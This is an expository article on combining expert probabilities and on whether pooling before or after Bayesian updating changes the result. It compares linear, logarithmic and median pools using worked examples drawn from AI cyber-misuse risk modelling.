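# Pooling expert probabilities before or after updating on new evidence

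## Two orders for combining forecasts and learning from evidence

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one. A panel of climate scientists, for example, may pool its opinions to give a government a single figure. People often supply their probabilities before all the evidence is in. When more evidence arrives, an analyst can either pool the original probabilities and update the result, or update each person's probability and pool the updated ones. Some pooling methods give the same answer in both orders, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Plain averaging, the best-known method, generally gives two different answers, and the difference can be large enough to change a decision.

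The choice of order matters in practice when assessing risks from AI systems, because collecting expert estimates takes weeks or months and new test results keep arriving in the meantime.

### Probabilities that experts supply

A probability can express a person's confidence in a hypothesis. Someone who gives it 0.5 is equally confident that it is true and that it is false, while someone who gives it 0.02 thinks it has one chance in fifty of being true. Such a probability doesn't require a record of past cases, so an expert can state one for a kind of event that has never happened.

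Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. O'Hagan (2018) describes the result as a subjective probability distribution for an uncertain quantity, and recommends following a recognised protocol because experts are prone to known biases when they judge probabilities.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI and outside specialists, illustrates how much work collecting expert estimates can take. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). For each quantity, every expert wrote down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those bounds. The group then met online to discuss the differences, led by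 skilled forecasters, and each expert gave a second and final set of answers alone. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates per expert, each with a written rationale.

The experts' answers are noisy. The researchers reasoned that experts whose estimates were far from the rest of the group's should report wide ranges of plausible values. Some did and others did not, and the rank correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One participant estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline (its value without any help from AI), and may have overlooked the baseline.

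### Where the numbers go

Estimates like these feed a risk model, a calculation that breaks a harm into steps and puts a number on each. In the SaferAI models, the expected yearly damage from one type of attack depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely a try is to succeed and how much damage a success does. An attack has to get through a series of steps to succeed. For each step, experts estimate the probability that the attacker completes it, given that the attacker completed the previous step and given the AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The probability of success is the product of these conditional probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample question: if a certain task is the hardest coding task an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a criminal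 group with full access to that system could develop this type of malware?

A measurable quantity that the estimates depend on in this way, such as the benchmark score, is a risk indicator. Experts give estimates for several hypothetical scores, so when a real score comes in, the modeller can set the indicator to that value and use the matching estimates. New scores arrive quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in May 2024. By the time Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55%.

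Other kinds of evidence have no place waiting for them. A red-team exercise, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, may finish months after the experts have handed in their numbers, and so may a trial that compares people working with and without AI. Reports of real attacks come whenever they come. Murray and colleagues keep to benchmarks for now and hope to bring in the rest as it accumulates. Someone will then have to work out what each new item does to probabilities that experts gave without it. (The numbers themselves are still tentative, and the SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on the exact values.)

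### Revising a probability

The rule for this comes from the British clergyman Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared after his death. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not-}H)\,P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. The likelihoods P(E | H) and P(E | not-H) are the probabilities of the evidence if H is true and if H is false.

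The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 (three to one) and a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

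The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. To get back from odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates updating with American death rates. Of about 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, some 2.4 million died within the year, so a person picked at random had a probability of about 0.009 of dying. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived, so learning that the person was in that age group gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 10. The odds of dying rise from 0.0088 to 0.089, and the probability rises to 0.082. The posterior is still small, despite the strong evidence, because the prior was so low.

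For a medical test that comes back positive, the likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. The same calculation applies to a pass-or-fail evaluation of an AI model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on the likelihoods, because scientists can frequently design an experiment so that everyone knows how probable each outcome would be under each hypothesis. Experts who all accept the same likelihoods share a common likelihood. An assessor who has an expert's prior and a likelihood ratio that the expert would accept can compute the expert's posterior without consulting the expert again.

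### Two pools

A pool, or pooling rule, is a formula that combines several experts' probability distributions into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, start with a list of possible worlds, which are mutually exclusive ways things could turn out. An event is a set of worlds, and its probability is the sum of its worlds' probabilities. Each of the n experts has a weight, written w₁ to wₙ, which is their share in the pool. The weights are never negative and sum to one.

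The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities:

$$P(A) = w_1 P_1(A) + \dots + w_n P_n(A)$$

for any event A. If three climate experts give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a certain rise in temperature, equal weights yield 0.5. If the first expert has a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the figure drops to 0.42. One can pool a single event this way and ignore all the others, which makes the rule easy to apply. The SaferAI team's aggregation amounts to an equal-weight linear pool. Their simulation picks an expert at random, takes every number in the model from that expert, and repeats, so that each of the nine has the same share in the final distribution.

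The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, replaces the arithmetic average with a geometric one. It works on worlds and takes two steps. For each world ω, raise every expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiply the results. These products will usually sum to less than one, so rescale them:

$$P(\omega) = c\,P_1(\omega)^{w_1} \cdots P_n(\omega)^{w_n}$$

where c is one divided by the sum of the products over all worlds. With two equally weighted experts, the product for each world is the square root of one probability times the other.

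When there are only two worlds, H true and H false, dividing the pooled probability of the first by that of the second cancels the constant c, so the pooled odds are the weighted geometric average of the experts' odds. For the three climate experts with equal weights, the odds are 3/7, 1 and 7/3. Their geometric average is 1, so the logarithmic pool gives 0.5, just as the linear pool does. The two pools match here because the experts' probabilities are symmetric around 0.5, and they generally differ otherwise.

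In a logarithmic pool, if any expert with a positive weight gives a world a probability of zero, the pooled probability of that world is also zero, whatever the other experts think. If this happened to every world, the pooled values could not be rescaled to sum to one, so Dietrich and List restrict the rule to experts who give every world a positive probability.

### One result, two experts

Let H be the hypothesis that a particular AI model materially raises the success rate of a given attack. Expert A gives H a probability of 0.5, Expert B gives it 0.02, and an assessor weights the two experts equally. An evaluation of the model later comes back positive. Both experts accept that this result had a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio is 8.

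If the experts' probabilities are pooled before updating, the linear pool averages 0.5 and 0.02 to get 0.26, which is odds of 0.26/0.74, or 0.351. Updating on the evidence multiplies these odds by 8, which gives odds of 2.81 and a probability of 0.738.

If the experts update before we average their forecasts, Expert A's odds go from 1 to 8, a probability of 0.889. Expert B's odds go from 1/49 to 8/49, a probability of 0.140. The average of the two probabilities is 0.515.

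Pooling first with the logarithmic pool gives H the square root of 0.5 × 0.02, which is 0.1, and its negation the square root of 0.5 × 0.98, which is 0.7. Dividing by their sum, 0.8, gives H a probability of 0.125, less than half the linear figure. The evaluation result then raises the odds from 1/7 to 8/7, a probability of 0.533.

If the assessor updates first, the experts' odds are 8 and 8/49, as before. Their geometric average is the square root of 64/49, which is again 8/7, so the probability is again 0.533.

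| | Before the result | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.26 | 0.738 | 0.515 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.125 | 0.533 | 0.533 |

One linear figure gives odds of nearly three to one that the model makes the attack more successful, and the other gives odds only slightly better than even. A company that had promised extra safeguards once the probability passed 0.6 would have to add them under the first figure but not the second. The logarithmic pool gives 0.533 in either order, so the assessor does not have to choose between two figures, but this agreement is not evidence that 0.533 is a better estimate than either linear figure.

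Suppose the assessor interviewed both experts in March, averaged their answers to 0.26, and revised that average to 0.738 when the evaluation result arrived in June. If the evaluators had finished in February, the experts would have taken the result into account themselves and given answers of 0.889 and 0.140, which average to 0.515. The experts, their starting opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases. Which figure should the assessor report, and does it matter that the interviews came before the result?

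## External Bayesianity and the logarithmic pool

The assessor has to choose between 0.738 and 0.515 only because the linear pool's result depends on whether pooling comes before or after updating. In 1964 the statistician Albert Madansky proposed a standard that rules out this dependence. His axiom, in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, is that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single person who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. The standard has an exact form, though whether a group has to meet it is open to dispute.

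### The definition

For each world ω, let the likelihood function L(ω) be the probability of the evidence if ω is the actual world. In Dietrich and List's example, a climate panel learns that a powerful technology for removing carbon from the air is in use. That news is more probable in worlds with low greenhouse gas concentrations, so L is higher there.

Updating a distribution P on this evidence gives a new distribution, written Pᴸ:

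$$P^L(\omega) = \frac{P(\omega)\,L(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} P(\omega')\,L(\omega')}$$

This is Bayes' rule for any number of worlds. The sum in the denominator is the predictive probability, the probability of the evidence under P before anyone saw it. Only the ratios between the values of L matter, because doubling every value doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The assessor therefore needed only the likelihood ratio of 8.

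Now write F for a pool. F is externally Bayesian if

$$F(P_1^L, \dots, P_n^L) = F(P_1, \dots, P_n)^L$$

for every set of expert distributions that the pool accepts and every likelihood function L with positive values. The left side updates first and the right side pools first. Every expert uses the same L, so the definition covers only evidence with a common likelihood. The equation also has to hold for all evidence. A linear pool satisfies it for some evidence, such as a result that is equally probable in every world, but that is not enough.

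### The proof

Dietrich and List show in a few lines that the logarithmic pool has the property. Start with the experts who update first. Expert i's posterior is

$$P_i^L(\omega) = \frac{P_i(\omega)\,L(\omega)}{m_i}$$

where mᵢ is that expert's predictive probability. To pool the posteriors, raise each one to the power of its expert's weight and multiply:

$$\prod_i P_i^L(\omega)^{w_i} = \frac{1}{\prod_i m_i^{w_i}} \times \prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i} \times L(\omega)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

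The first factor on the right is the same number in every world, so it disappears when we rescale the result to sum to one. The last factor is L raised to the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to one, it is simply L(ω), and the pooled posterior is proportional to

$$\prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i} \times L(\omega)$$

If the assessor pools first, the pooled prior is proportional to the product of the P_i(ω)^{w_i}. Updating multiplies it by L(ω), which gives the same expression as updating first. Both distributions are proportional to this expression and sum to one, so they are identical.

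This is easier to see for a yes/no hypothesis, where the logarithmic pool is a weighted average of the experts' log odds, the natural logarithms of their odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log odds measure the strength of evidence, and that each new piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Expert A's log odds are 0 and Expert B's are −3.89, so their average is −1.95. The evaluation result adds 2.08 to both experts' log odds, which raises the average by the same amount as adding 2.08 after averaging. Either way, the result is 0.13, which corresponds to the same probability as before, 0.533.

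### Weights that do not sum to one

Forecasters sometimes move a pooled probability further from 0.5, which they call extremising. The usual reason is that people with different information know more together than any of them does alone. One method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. For a logarithmic pool of two equally weighted experts, a power of 1.5 is equivalent to giving each expert a weight of 0.75, so the weights sum to 1.5.

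If the assessor pools first, extremising lowers the odds from 1/7 to 0.054. The evaluation result then multiplies them by 8, giving odds of 0.432 and a probability of 0.302. If the experts update first, their pooled odds are 8/7, which extremising raises to 1.222, giving a probability of 0.550.

The proof shows that the gap arises because L enters the pool with an exponent of 1.5 when the experts update first. A likelihood ratio of 8 then has the effect of one of 22.6, instead of the 8 it would have if the assessor pooled first. The two sets of odds therefore differ by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8, whatever the experts initially believed. The gap widens with stronger evidence, to a factor of 10 for a likelihood ratio of 100.

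Weights that sum to less than one have the opposite effect. If they sum to 0.5 and the experts update first, a likelihood ratio of 8 shrinks to 2.83. The multiplicative pool multiplies the experts' probabilities without exponents, which amounts to giving each expert a weight of one. Two experts who update first therefore count the same evaluation twice, though the pool suits experts whose evidence is separate. In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a survey of pooling rules, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) find that neither this pool nor a more general version with arbitrary weights is externally Bayesian. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that putting the logarithmic formula into Madansky's equation forces the weights to sum to one, so two experts on an equal footing each get a weight of one half.

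An extremised pool can still be externally Bayesian if we include its hidden baseline as a third expert. Raising odds to a power pushes them away from even odds, so the baseline expert gives H a probability of 0.5. Its weight is −0.5, which makes the three weights sum to one. Before the evaluation, the baseline's odds are 1, so it changes nothing and the assessor still gets 0.302 by pooling first. If the experts update first, the baseline has to update too; the 0.550 came from leaving it at even odds. Updating raises the baseline's odds to 8. With a weight of −0.5, this reduces the pooled odds from 1.222 to 0.432, and the probability is again 0.302.

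*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that, whatever the weights sum to, pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling after when the evidence rules out some worlds without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. The likelihood of such evidence is 0 or 1 in every world, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it.

An assessor could try to exploit this by asking the experts about four worlds, which combine H true or false with a positive or negative evaluation. A positive result rules out two of these worlds, and the extremised pool gives 0.550 in both orders. But it does so by changing likelihoods that both experts accept. Pooling raises the probability of a positive result from 0.8 to 0.889 if H is true, and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.036 if H is false. The power exaggerates what the experts know about the test along with their opinions about H. A logarithmic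 pool whose weights sum to one keeps the likelihoods at 0.8 and 0.1.

### Is the logarithmic pool the only one?

*Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023), *LLM-Prior* (2025) and *Information from coincidences* (2026) all state that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian pool. The theorems they rely on have conditions, and the claim is false without them.

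Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula "under certain regularity conditions". Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, state these conditions. The experts must be judging a continuous quantity, such as the cost of an attack, so that each supplies a probability density, a curve whose height shows how probable values near each point are. Apart from rescaling, the height of the pooled curve at a point may depend only on the heights of the experts' curves at that point, and the same formula must apply at every point.

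Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, allowed the formula to vary from point to point. The pools that qualify then have the form

$$P(\omega) = c\,g(\omega)\,P_1(\omega)^{w_1} \cdots P_n(\omega)^{w_n}$$

where g is a fixed positive function. The weights still have to sum to one, but some of them may be negative, like the baseline's weight above. Faria and Smith add that the theorem needs a space that one can divide into at least four parts with non-zero probability. A yes/no question has only two.

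Koliander and colleagues suggest using the extra factor to represent the opinion of whoever does the pooling. Suppose this assessor thinks that experts tend to underestimate AI risks, and picks a g that doubles the odds of H. In the running example, the pooled probability becomes 0.222 before the evaluation and 0.696 after it, whether pooling or updating comes first. The drawback is that if two experts both said 0.5, the pooled probability would be 0.667. For densities, Koliander and colleagues report that the factor disappears, leaving only the logarithmic pool, if the pool must also adopt any distribution that all the experts share.

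Genest, McConway and Schervish also characterised every externally Bayesian pool, including those whose value at a point depends on the experts' opinions elsewhere. Koliander and colleagues say these pools have no simple common structure, but Dietrich and List describe an important group of them. In this group, the weights in a logarithmic pool may depend on the experts' opinions, as long as updating on a common likelihood never changes the weights.

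Expert A's odds are 49 times Expert B's both before and after the evaluation, because the evidence multiplies both by 8. A cautious assessor could give the more worried of two experts three quarters of the weight whenever their odds differ by more than a factor of ten. Expert A would then have a weight of 0.75 both times, and the pooled probability would rise from 0.274 before the evaluation to 0.751 after it, whether the assessor pooled before or after updating. A rule that gave more weight to whichever expert was closer to 0.5 would not work, because the evaluation moves Expert A away from 0.5 and Expert B towards it.

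The cautious rule is externally Bayesian and adopts any opinion on which the experts agree. The uniqueness theorems exclude it by requiring that the pooled probability of a world depend only on the experts' probabilities for that world. Dietrich and List call the additional axioms "technical and arguably not independently compelling" and conclude that nobody has yet derived the logarithmic pool from fully convincing principles. The difficulty is that wanting the order of pooling and updating not to matter is a reason to accept external Bayesianity, but not a reason to restrict which numbers the formula may use. Faria and Smith also describe the restriction as strong and rather arbitrary, particularly for distributions over several variables.

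Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* combines the members' values as well as their beliefs. It requires the group's preferences to follow expected utility and to evolve by Bayesian updating. If the aggregation rule is also continuous and respects unanimous preferences in a minimal sense, it must average the members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. This derivation doesn't need the world-by-world condition, but it applies to groups that are choosing what to do as well as what to believe.

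### The median

The median is a popular alternative to averaging, and for a yes/no hypothesis it too can be externally Bayesian. If a third expert, Expert C, gives H a probability of 0.2, the median of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.2 is 0.2, or odds of 1/4. The evaluation result raises these odds to 2, a probability of 0.667. If the experts update first, their probabilities are 0.889, 0.140 and 0.667, and the median is again 0.667.

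This works because a common likelihood ratio multiplies every expert's odds by the same positive number, which keeps the experts in the same order. Expert C is therefore in the middle both before and after the evaluation. The median is a logarithmic pool that gives all the weight to the middle expert, and common evidence cannot change who that is.

The number of experts has to be odd. With an even number, the usual median averages the two middle probabilities, which brings back the problem with the linear pool. With only Experts A and B, the median is the same as the linear pool.

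With an odd number of experts, the median for "H is false" is one minus the median for "H is true", so the median needs no rescaling and depends only on the experts' probabilities for the world in question. It satisfies the condition that the cautious rule fails, but it isn't a logarithmic pool with fixed weights. This is why the uniqueness theorems must require more than two worlds. Many questions in AI risk models are yes/no, such as whether an attacker completes a given step, and for these the claim that only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian is wrong.

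The median stops working with three worlds. Suppose that three experts give these probabilities:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Expert Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expert Z | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The medians sum to 0.8, so rescaling makes them 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Then evidence arrives with a likelihood of 0.8 in World 1 and 0.2 in the other two. Pooling first gives World 1 a probability of 0.571, while updating first gives it 0.594.

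This happens because updating changes the experts' order. Bayes' rule divides each expert's numbers by the probability that expert gave the evidence, and Expert X's was the highest. X's probability for World 2 therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.107, below Expert Z's 0.154, and Z becomes the middle expert for that world.

If an assessor takes the median of the experts' odds instead of their probabilities, the median odds between any two worlds respond correctly to evidence, but the odds for different pairs are inconsistent. Here the median odds are 0.5 for World 1 against World 2 and 1.67 for World 2 against World 3. Together they imply odds of 0.83 for World 1 against World 3, but the median of the experts' odds for that pair is 0.67. The assessor could avoid the inconsistency by comparing every world with one reference world, and the result would be externally Bayesian. But the choice of reference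 is arbitrary, and it affects the answer. World 1 gets a probability of 0.22, 0.24 or 0.20 depending on whether the reference is World 1, 2 or 3.

### Evidence about distinctions the pool left out

The logarithmic pool's guarantee applies to the list of worlds the assessor pooled over. It can fail if the evidence depends on a distinction the list leaves out.

A commenter on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a forum post about this problem, gives an example with dice. Someone rolls one, five or six 20-sided dice and announces that the highest number was 20. The probability of this is 5% with one die, 22.6% with five and 26.5% with six. If we ask only whether there were five dice, we merge the other two possibilities, and people who agree on these three figures can disagree about how probable a 20 is without five dice, because that depends on how probable they thought one die and six dice were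 before the roll. A person who thought them equally probable would expect a 20 about 15.7% of the time if there were not five dice, so the roll is evidence for five. A person who thought six dice nine times as probable as one would expect it 24.3% of the time, so the same roll is weak evidence against five.

The same thing can happen with the hypothesis that an AI model makes an attack more successful. Suppose that the model could do this by writing phishing emails or malware. Expert A's 0.5 consists of 0.4 for phishing and 0.1 for malware, and Expert B's 0.02 consists of 0.002 for phishing and 0.018 for malware. This time the evaluation tests only malware. Both experts accept that a positive result has a probability of 0.8 if the model helps with malware and 0.1 otherwise. Expert A, who was mostly worried about phishing, has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 for H as a whole, while Expert B has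 one of 7.3. An assessor who kept only the pooled 0.125 has no common likelihood ratio with which to update it.

If the assessor pools all three worlds, the guarantee returns. The pooled probability of H is 0.092 before the evaluation and 0.344 after it, whether the assessor pools or updates first. (If each expert updates and the assessor then pools only their probabilities for H, the figure is 0.374.)

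The pooled figure before the evaluation has also changed, from 0.125 to 0.092, although neither expert has changed their mind. The logarithmic pool penalises disagreement within H as well as disagreement about H. Experts A and B disagree about how an attack would benefit, and this affects the pool only when phishing and malware are listed as separate worlds. Merging them would have been harmless if both experts had divided H between phishing and malware in the same proportions.

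Linear pools don't have this problem, since adding up averages gives the same result as averaging sums. However, Koliander and colleagues prove that if an externally Bayesian pool makes the probability of every event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, it must copy a single expert. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker requirement, that pooling before or after learning that a proposition is true gives the same result. If there are at least three worlds, pooling event by event forces the group to use a weighted average, which meets this requirement only if one person has all the weight.

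An assessor who uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to choose a list of worlds before the evidence arrives. To test the list, the assessor can ask whether the experts would agree on the probability of each expected kind of result within every world. The list is too coarse if, for example, "H is true" covers both phishing and malware and an evaluation might test only one of them.

### A single zero

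If any expert gives a world a probability of zero, its probability in the logarithmic pool is also zero. This veto is permanent because updating multiplies the pooled probability by the likelihood, so no number of positive evaluations or reported attacks can raise that probability above zero. Likewise, an expert who is certain of H vetoes the possibility that H is false.

Very small probabilities can do nearly as much damage. Suppose that eight of nine equally weighted experts give H a probability of 0.5, and the ninth says one in a million. The linear pool gives 0.444 and the logarithmic pool 0.177. As the ninth expert's probability approaches zero, so does the logarithmic pool. Similarly, Carvalho and colleagues warn that for continuous quantities the logarithmic pool keeps only the values that every expert considers possible, and that an expert with a very narrow distribution can dominate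 it. They suggest that the analyst can use outside considerations to exclude an expert whose range is too narrow.

Replacing a zero with a small number avoids the absolute veto, but the assessor then has to choose the number. If the ninth expert says zero, replacing it with 0.001 gives a pooled probability of 0.317, while replacing it with one in a million gives 0.177. It would be better to ask the expert for the original figure, since they may have rounded a small probability down to zero.

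External Bayesianity does not require the veto, which comes from the logarithmic formula. For a yes/no question, the median of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.2, and new evidence changes it just as it would if the lowest probability were 0.02.

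## Why the order changes the answer for a linear pool

In the running example, a linear pool gives 0.738 if we pool first and 0.515 if we update first. Both figures are weighted averages of the same two posteriors, 0.889 and 0.140, and they differ only in the weights.

### How updating changes the weights

As before, mᵢ is expert i's predictive probability. Write m̄ for the weighted average of the mᵢ. When the assessor pools first, the pooled probability of a world ω is the sum of the wᵢPᵢ(ω). Bayes' rule multiplies this by L(ω) and divides by the pool's own predictive probability, which is m̄:

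$$P^L(\omega) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\omega)\,L(\omega)}{\bar m}$$

The product Pᵢ(ω)L(ω) also appears in expert i's own update, where dividing it by mᵢ gives the expert's posterior. It therefore equals mᵢ times that posterior, and substituting this gives

$$P^L(\omega) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,m_i}{\bar m}\,P_i^L(\omega)$$

Updating a linear pool gives the same result as updating each expert and then averaging the posteriors with new weights. Each new weight is the old one multiplied by mᵢ/m̄, so experts who gave the evidence a higher probability than average gain weight, and those who gave it a lower one lose weight.

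Expert A gave the positive evaluation a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is 0.45. Expert B gave it 0.114, so the average is 0.282. Multiplying each expert's weight by that expert's probability for the evaluation, then dividing by the average, raises Expert A's weight from 0.5 to 0.798 and lowers Expert B's from 0.5 to 0.202. Averaging the experts' updated probabilities, 0.889 and 0.140, with these new weights gives 0.738.

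Suppose the assessor runs a simulation like SaferAI's, which picks an expert at random for each run, and each expert is picked for 1,000 of the 2,000 runs. In Expert A's runs, H is true 500 times, and the evaluation is positive in 400 of those and in 50 of the others. In Expert B's runs, H is true 20 times, and the evaluation is positive in 16 of those and in 98 of the others. When the real result turns out to be positive, the assessor discards every run with a negative one. This leaves 564 runs, and H is true in 416 of them, or 0.738. Expert A accounts for 450 of the remaining runs, although the assessor never decided to trust Expert A more. To get 0.515 instead, the assessor would have to add more of Expert B's positive runs until the two experts had equal numbers again.

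Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, show that the new weights also follow from Bayes' rule if the assessor treats the choice of expert as another unknown. The old weights are then the experts' prior probabilities, and the new ones are their posterior probabilities. Bayesian model averaging, described by Koliander and colleagues, combines statistical models in the same way, weighting each model's posterior by that model's probability given the data. Evans and Guo interpret an expert's weight more loosely, as the assessor's confidence in that expert's prior relative to the others, because experts are not rival models of which exactly one is true. Whether the evidence should change that confidence is a separate question.

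Updating first leaves the weights unchanged because Bayes' rule divides by each expert's predictive probability mᵢ, and the resulting posterior doesn't show how large mᵢ was. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) points out that these predictive probabilities are a likelihood over the experts' distributions instead of over worlds. An assessor who receives only the posteriors 0.889 and 0.140, without the likelihoods, can't tell which expert gave the evidence a higher probability.

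An assessor who pools first will get 0.515 only by starting with weights of 0.202 on Expert A and 0.798 on Expert B. Those weights give H a probability of 0.117 before the evaluation, less than half of the 0.26 that equal weights gave.

Updating a linear pool changes the experts' weights, even if the assessor chose them carefully. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts about the flow of steel through the US economy. They weighted the experts by their answers to seeding questions, which the researchers could check against known answers. They then combined the experts' distributions into a prior and updated it on published data. If a pool like this is linear, updating it changes the weights set by the seeding questions.

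Evans and Guo place the linear and logarithmic pools in one family. Each member raises the experts' probabilities to a power t, takes the weighted average, undoes the power and rescales. A power of 1 gives the linear pool, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as t approaches zero. Updating multiplies each expert's weight by mᵢ raised to the power t, so the weights stay fixed only in the logarithmic pool. A power of −1 gives the harmonic pool, in which experts who found the evidence more surprising gain weight. In the running example, the harmonic pool gives 0.317 if the assessor pools first and 0.552 if the experts update first, a difference in the opposite direction from the linear pool's.

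An expert who gave the evidence a probability of zero has no posterior. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine asking two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. One is certain that he is human and gives New Jersey 0.85. The other is certain that he is an extraterrestrial and gives New Jersey 0.9. If the assessor averages their distributions and then learns that Nixon is human, the second professor's weight drops to zero and the pooled probability of New Jersey is 0.85. Updating first is impossible, because Bayes' rule would divide the second professor's probabilities by zero.

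### The size of the gap

Write qᵢ for expert i's posterior probability of H. Subtracting the update-first answer from the pool-first answer leaves

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{w_i m_i}{\bar m} - w_i\right) q_i = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(m_i - \bar m)\,q_i}{\bar m}$$

The weighted differences between the mᵢ and their average sum to zero, so subtracting the average posterior q̄ from every qᵢ changes nothing. The gap is therefore

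$$\text{pool first} - \text{update first} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(m_i - \bar m)(q_i - \bar q)}{\bar m}$$

The numerator is the weighted covariance between the experts' predictive probabilities and their posteriors. It is positive if the experts who gave the evidence higher probability also tend to have higher posteriors, and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

In the running example, each expert's predictive probability is 0.168 from the average, and each posterior is 0.374 from the average. Expert A is above both averages and Expert B is below both, so the covariance is 0.168 × 0.374, or 0.0629. Dividing by the average predictive probability, 0.282, gives 0.223, the difference between pooling first (0.738) and updating first (0.515).

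Biologists know this formula as part of the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives a version in which selection changes the average by the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by average fitness. Here the experts are the population, their weights are its frequencies, predictive probability is fitness and the posterior is the trait. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) treats Bayesian updating in the same way, with relative likelihood in place of relative fitness. The comparison doesn't show that the reweighted answer is better, since a trait can be selected for without being desirable.

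The gap can be much larger than 0.223. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines two experts on a disease outbreak. Alice gives "no outbreak" a probability of 0.9 and "mild" 0.1, while Bob is certain that the outbreak is severe. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. With equal weights, updating first gives "severe" a probability of 0.5. Pooling first gives it 0.909, because Bob had given an outbreak a probability of 1 and Alice only 0.1, so his opinion gets ten times the weight of hers after the update.

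However large the gap, both answers lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, because both are averages of them. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, propose that a group avoid the problem by keeping every weighted average of its members' distributions instead of choosing one. Updating all of these averages gives the same set as updating the experts and then taking every weighted average of their posteriors. For Experts A and B, the range for H is 0.02 to 0.5 before the evaluation and 0.140 to 0.889 after it, in either order. Kyburg and Pittarelli object that such a set contains distributions that none of the experts would accept, such as averages in which two events are related although every expert thinks them independent. The range after the evaluation also includes values on both sides of 0.6, so it doesn't settle whether the company must add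 the extra safeguards it promised above that level.

### Which order gives the higher estimate

For a yes/no hypothesis H and a common likelihood, the sign of the gap depends only on whether the evidence is more probable when H is true or when it is false. Experts with higher priors always have higher posteriors. If the evidence is more probable when H is true, these experts also gave it a higher predictive probability, so the covariance is positive and pooling first gives the higher figure. If the evidence is more probable when H is false, the covariance is negative and pooling first gives the lower figure.

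Suppose the evaluation had come back negative, a result with probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false. Expert A gave this result a probability of 0.55 and Expert B gave it 0.886, so pooling first shifts weight toward Expert B. Pooling first lowers the probability of H from 0.26 to 0.072, while updating first lowers it only to 0.093. A linear pool of yes/no forecasts moves further when the assessor pools first, whether the evidence is for or against H.

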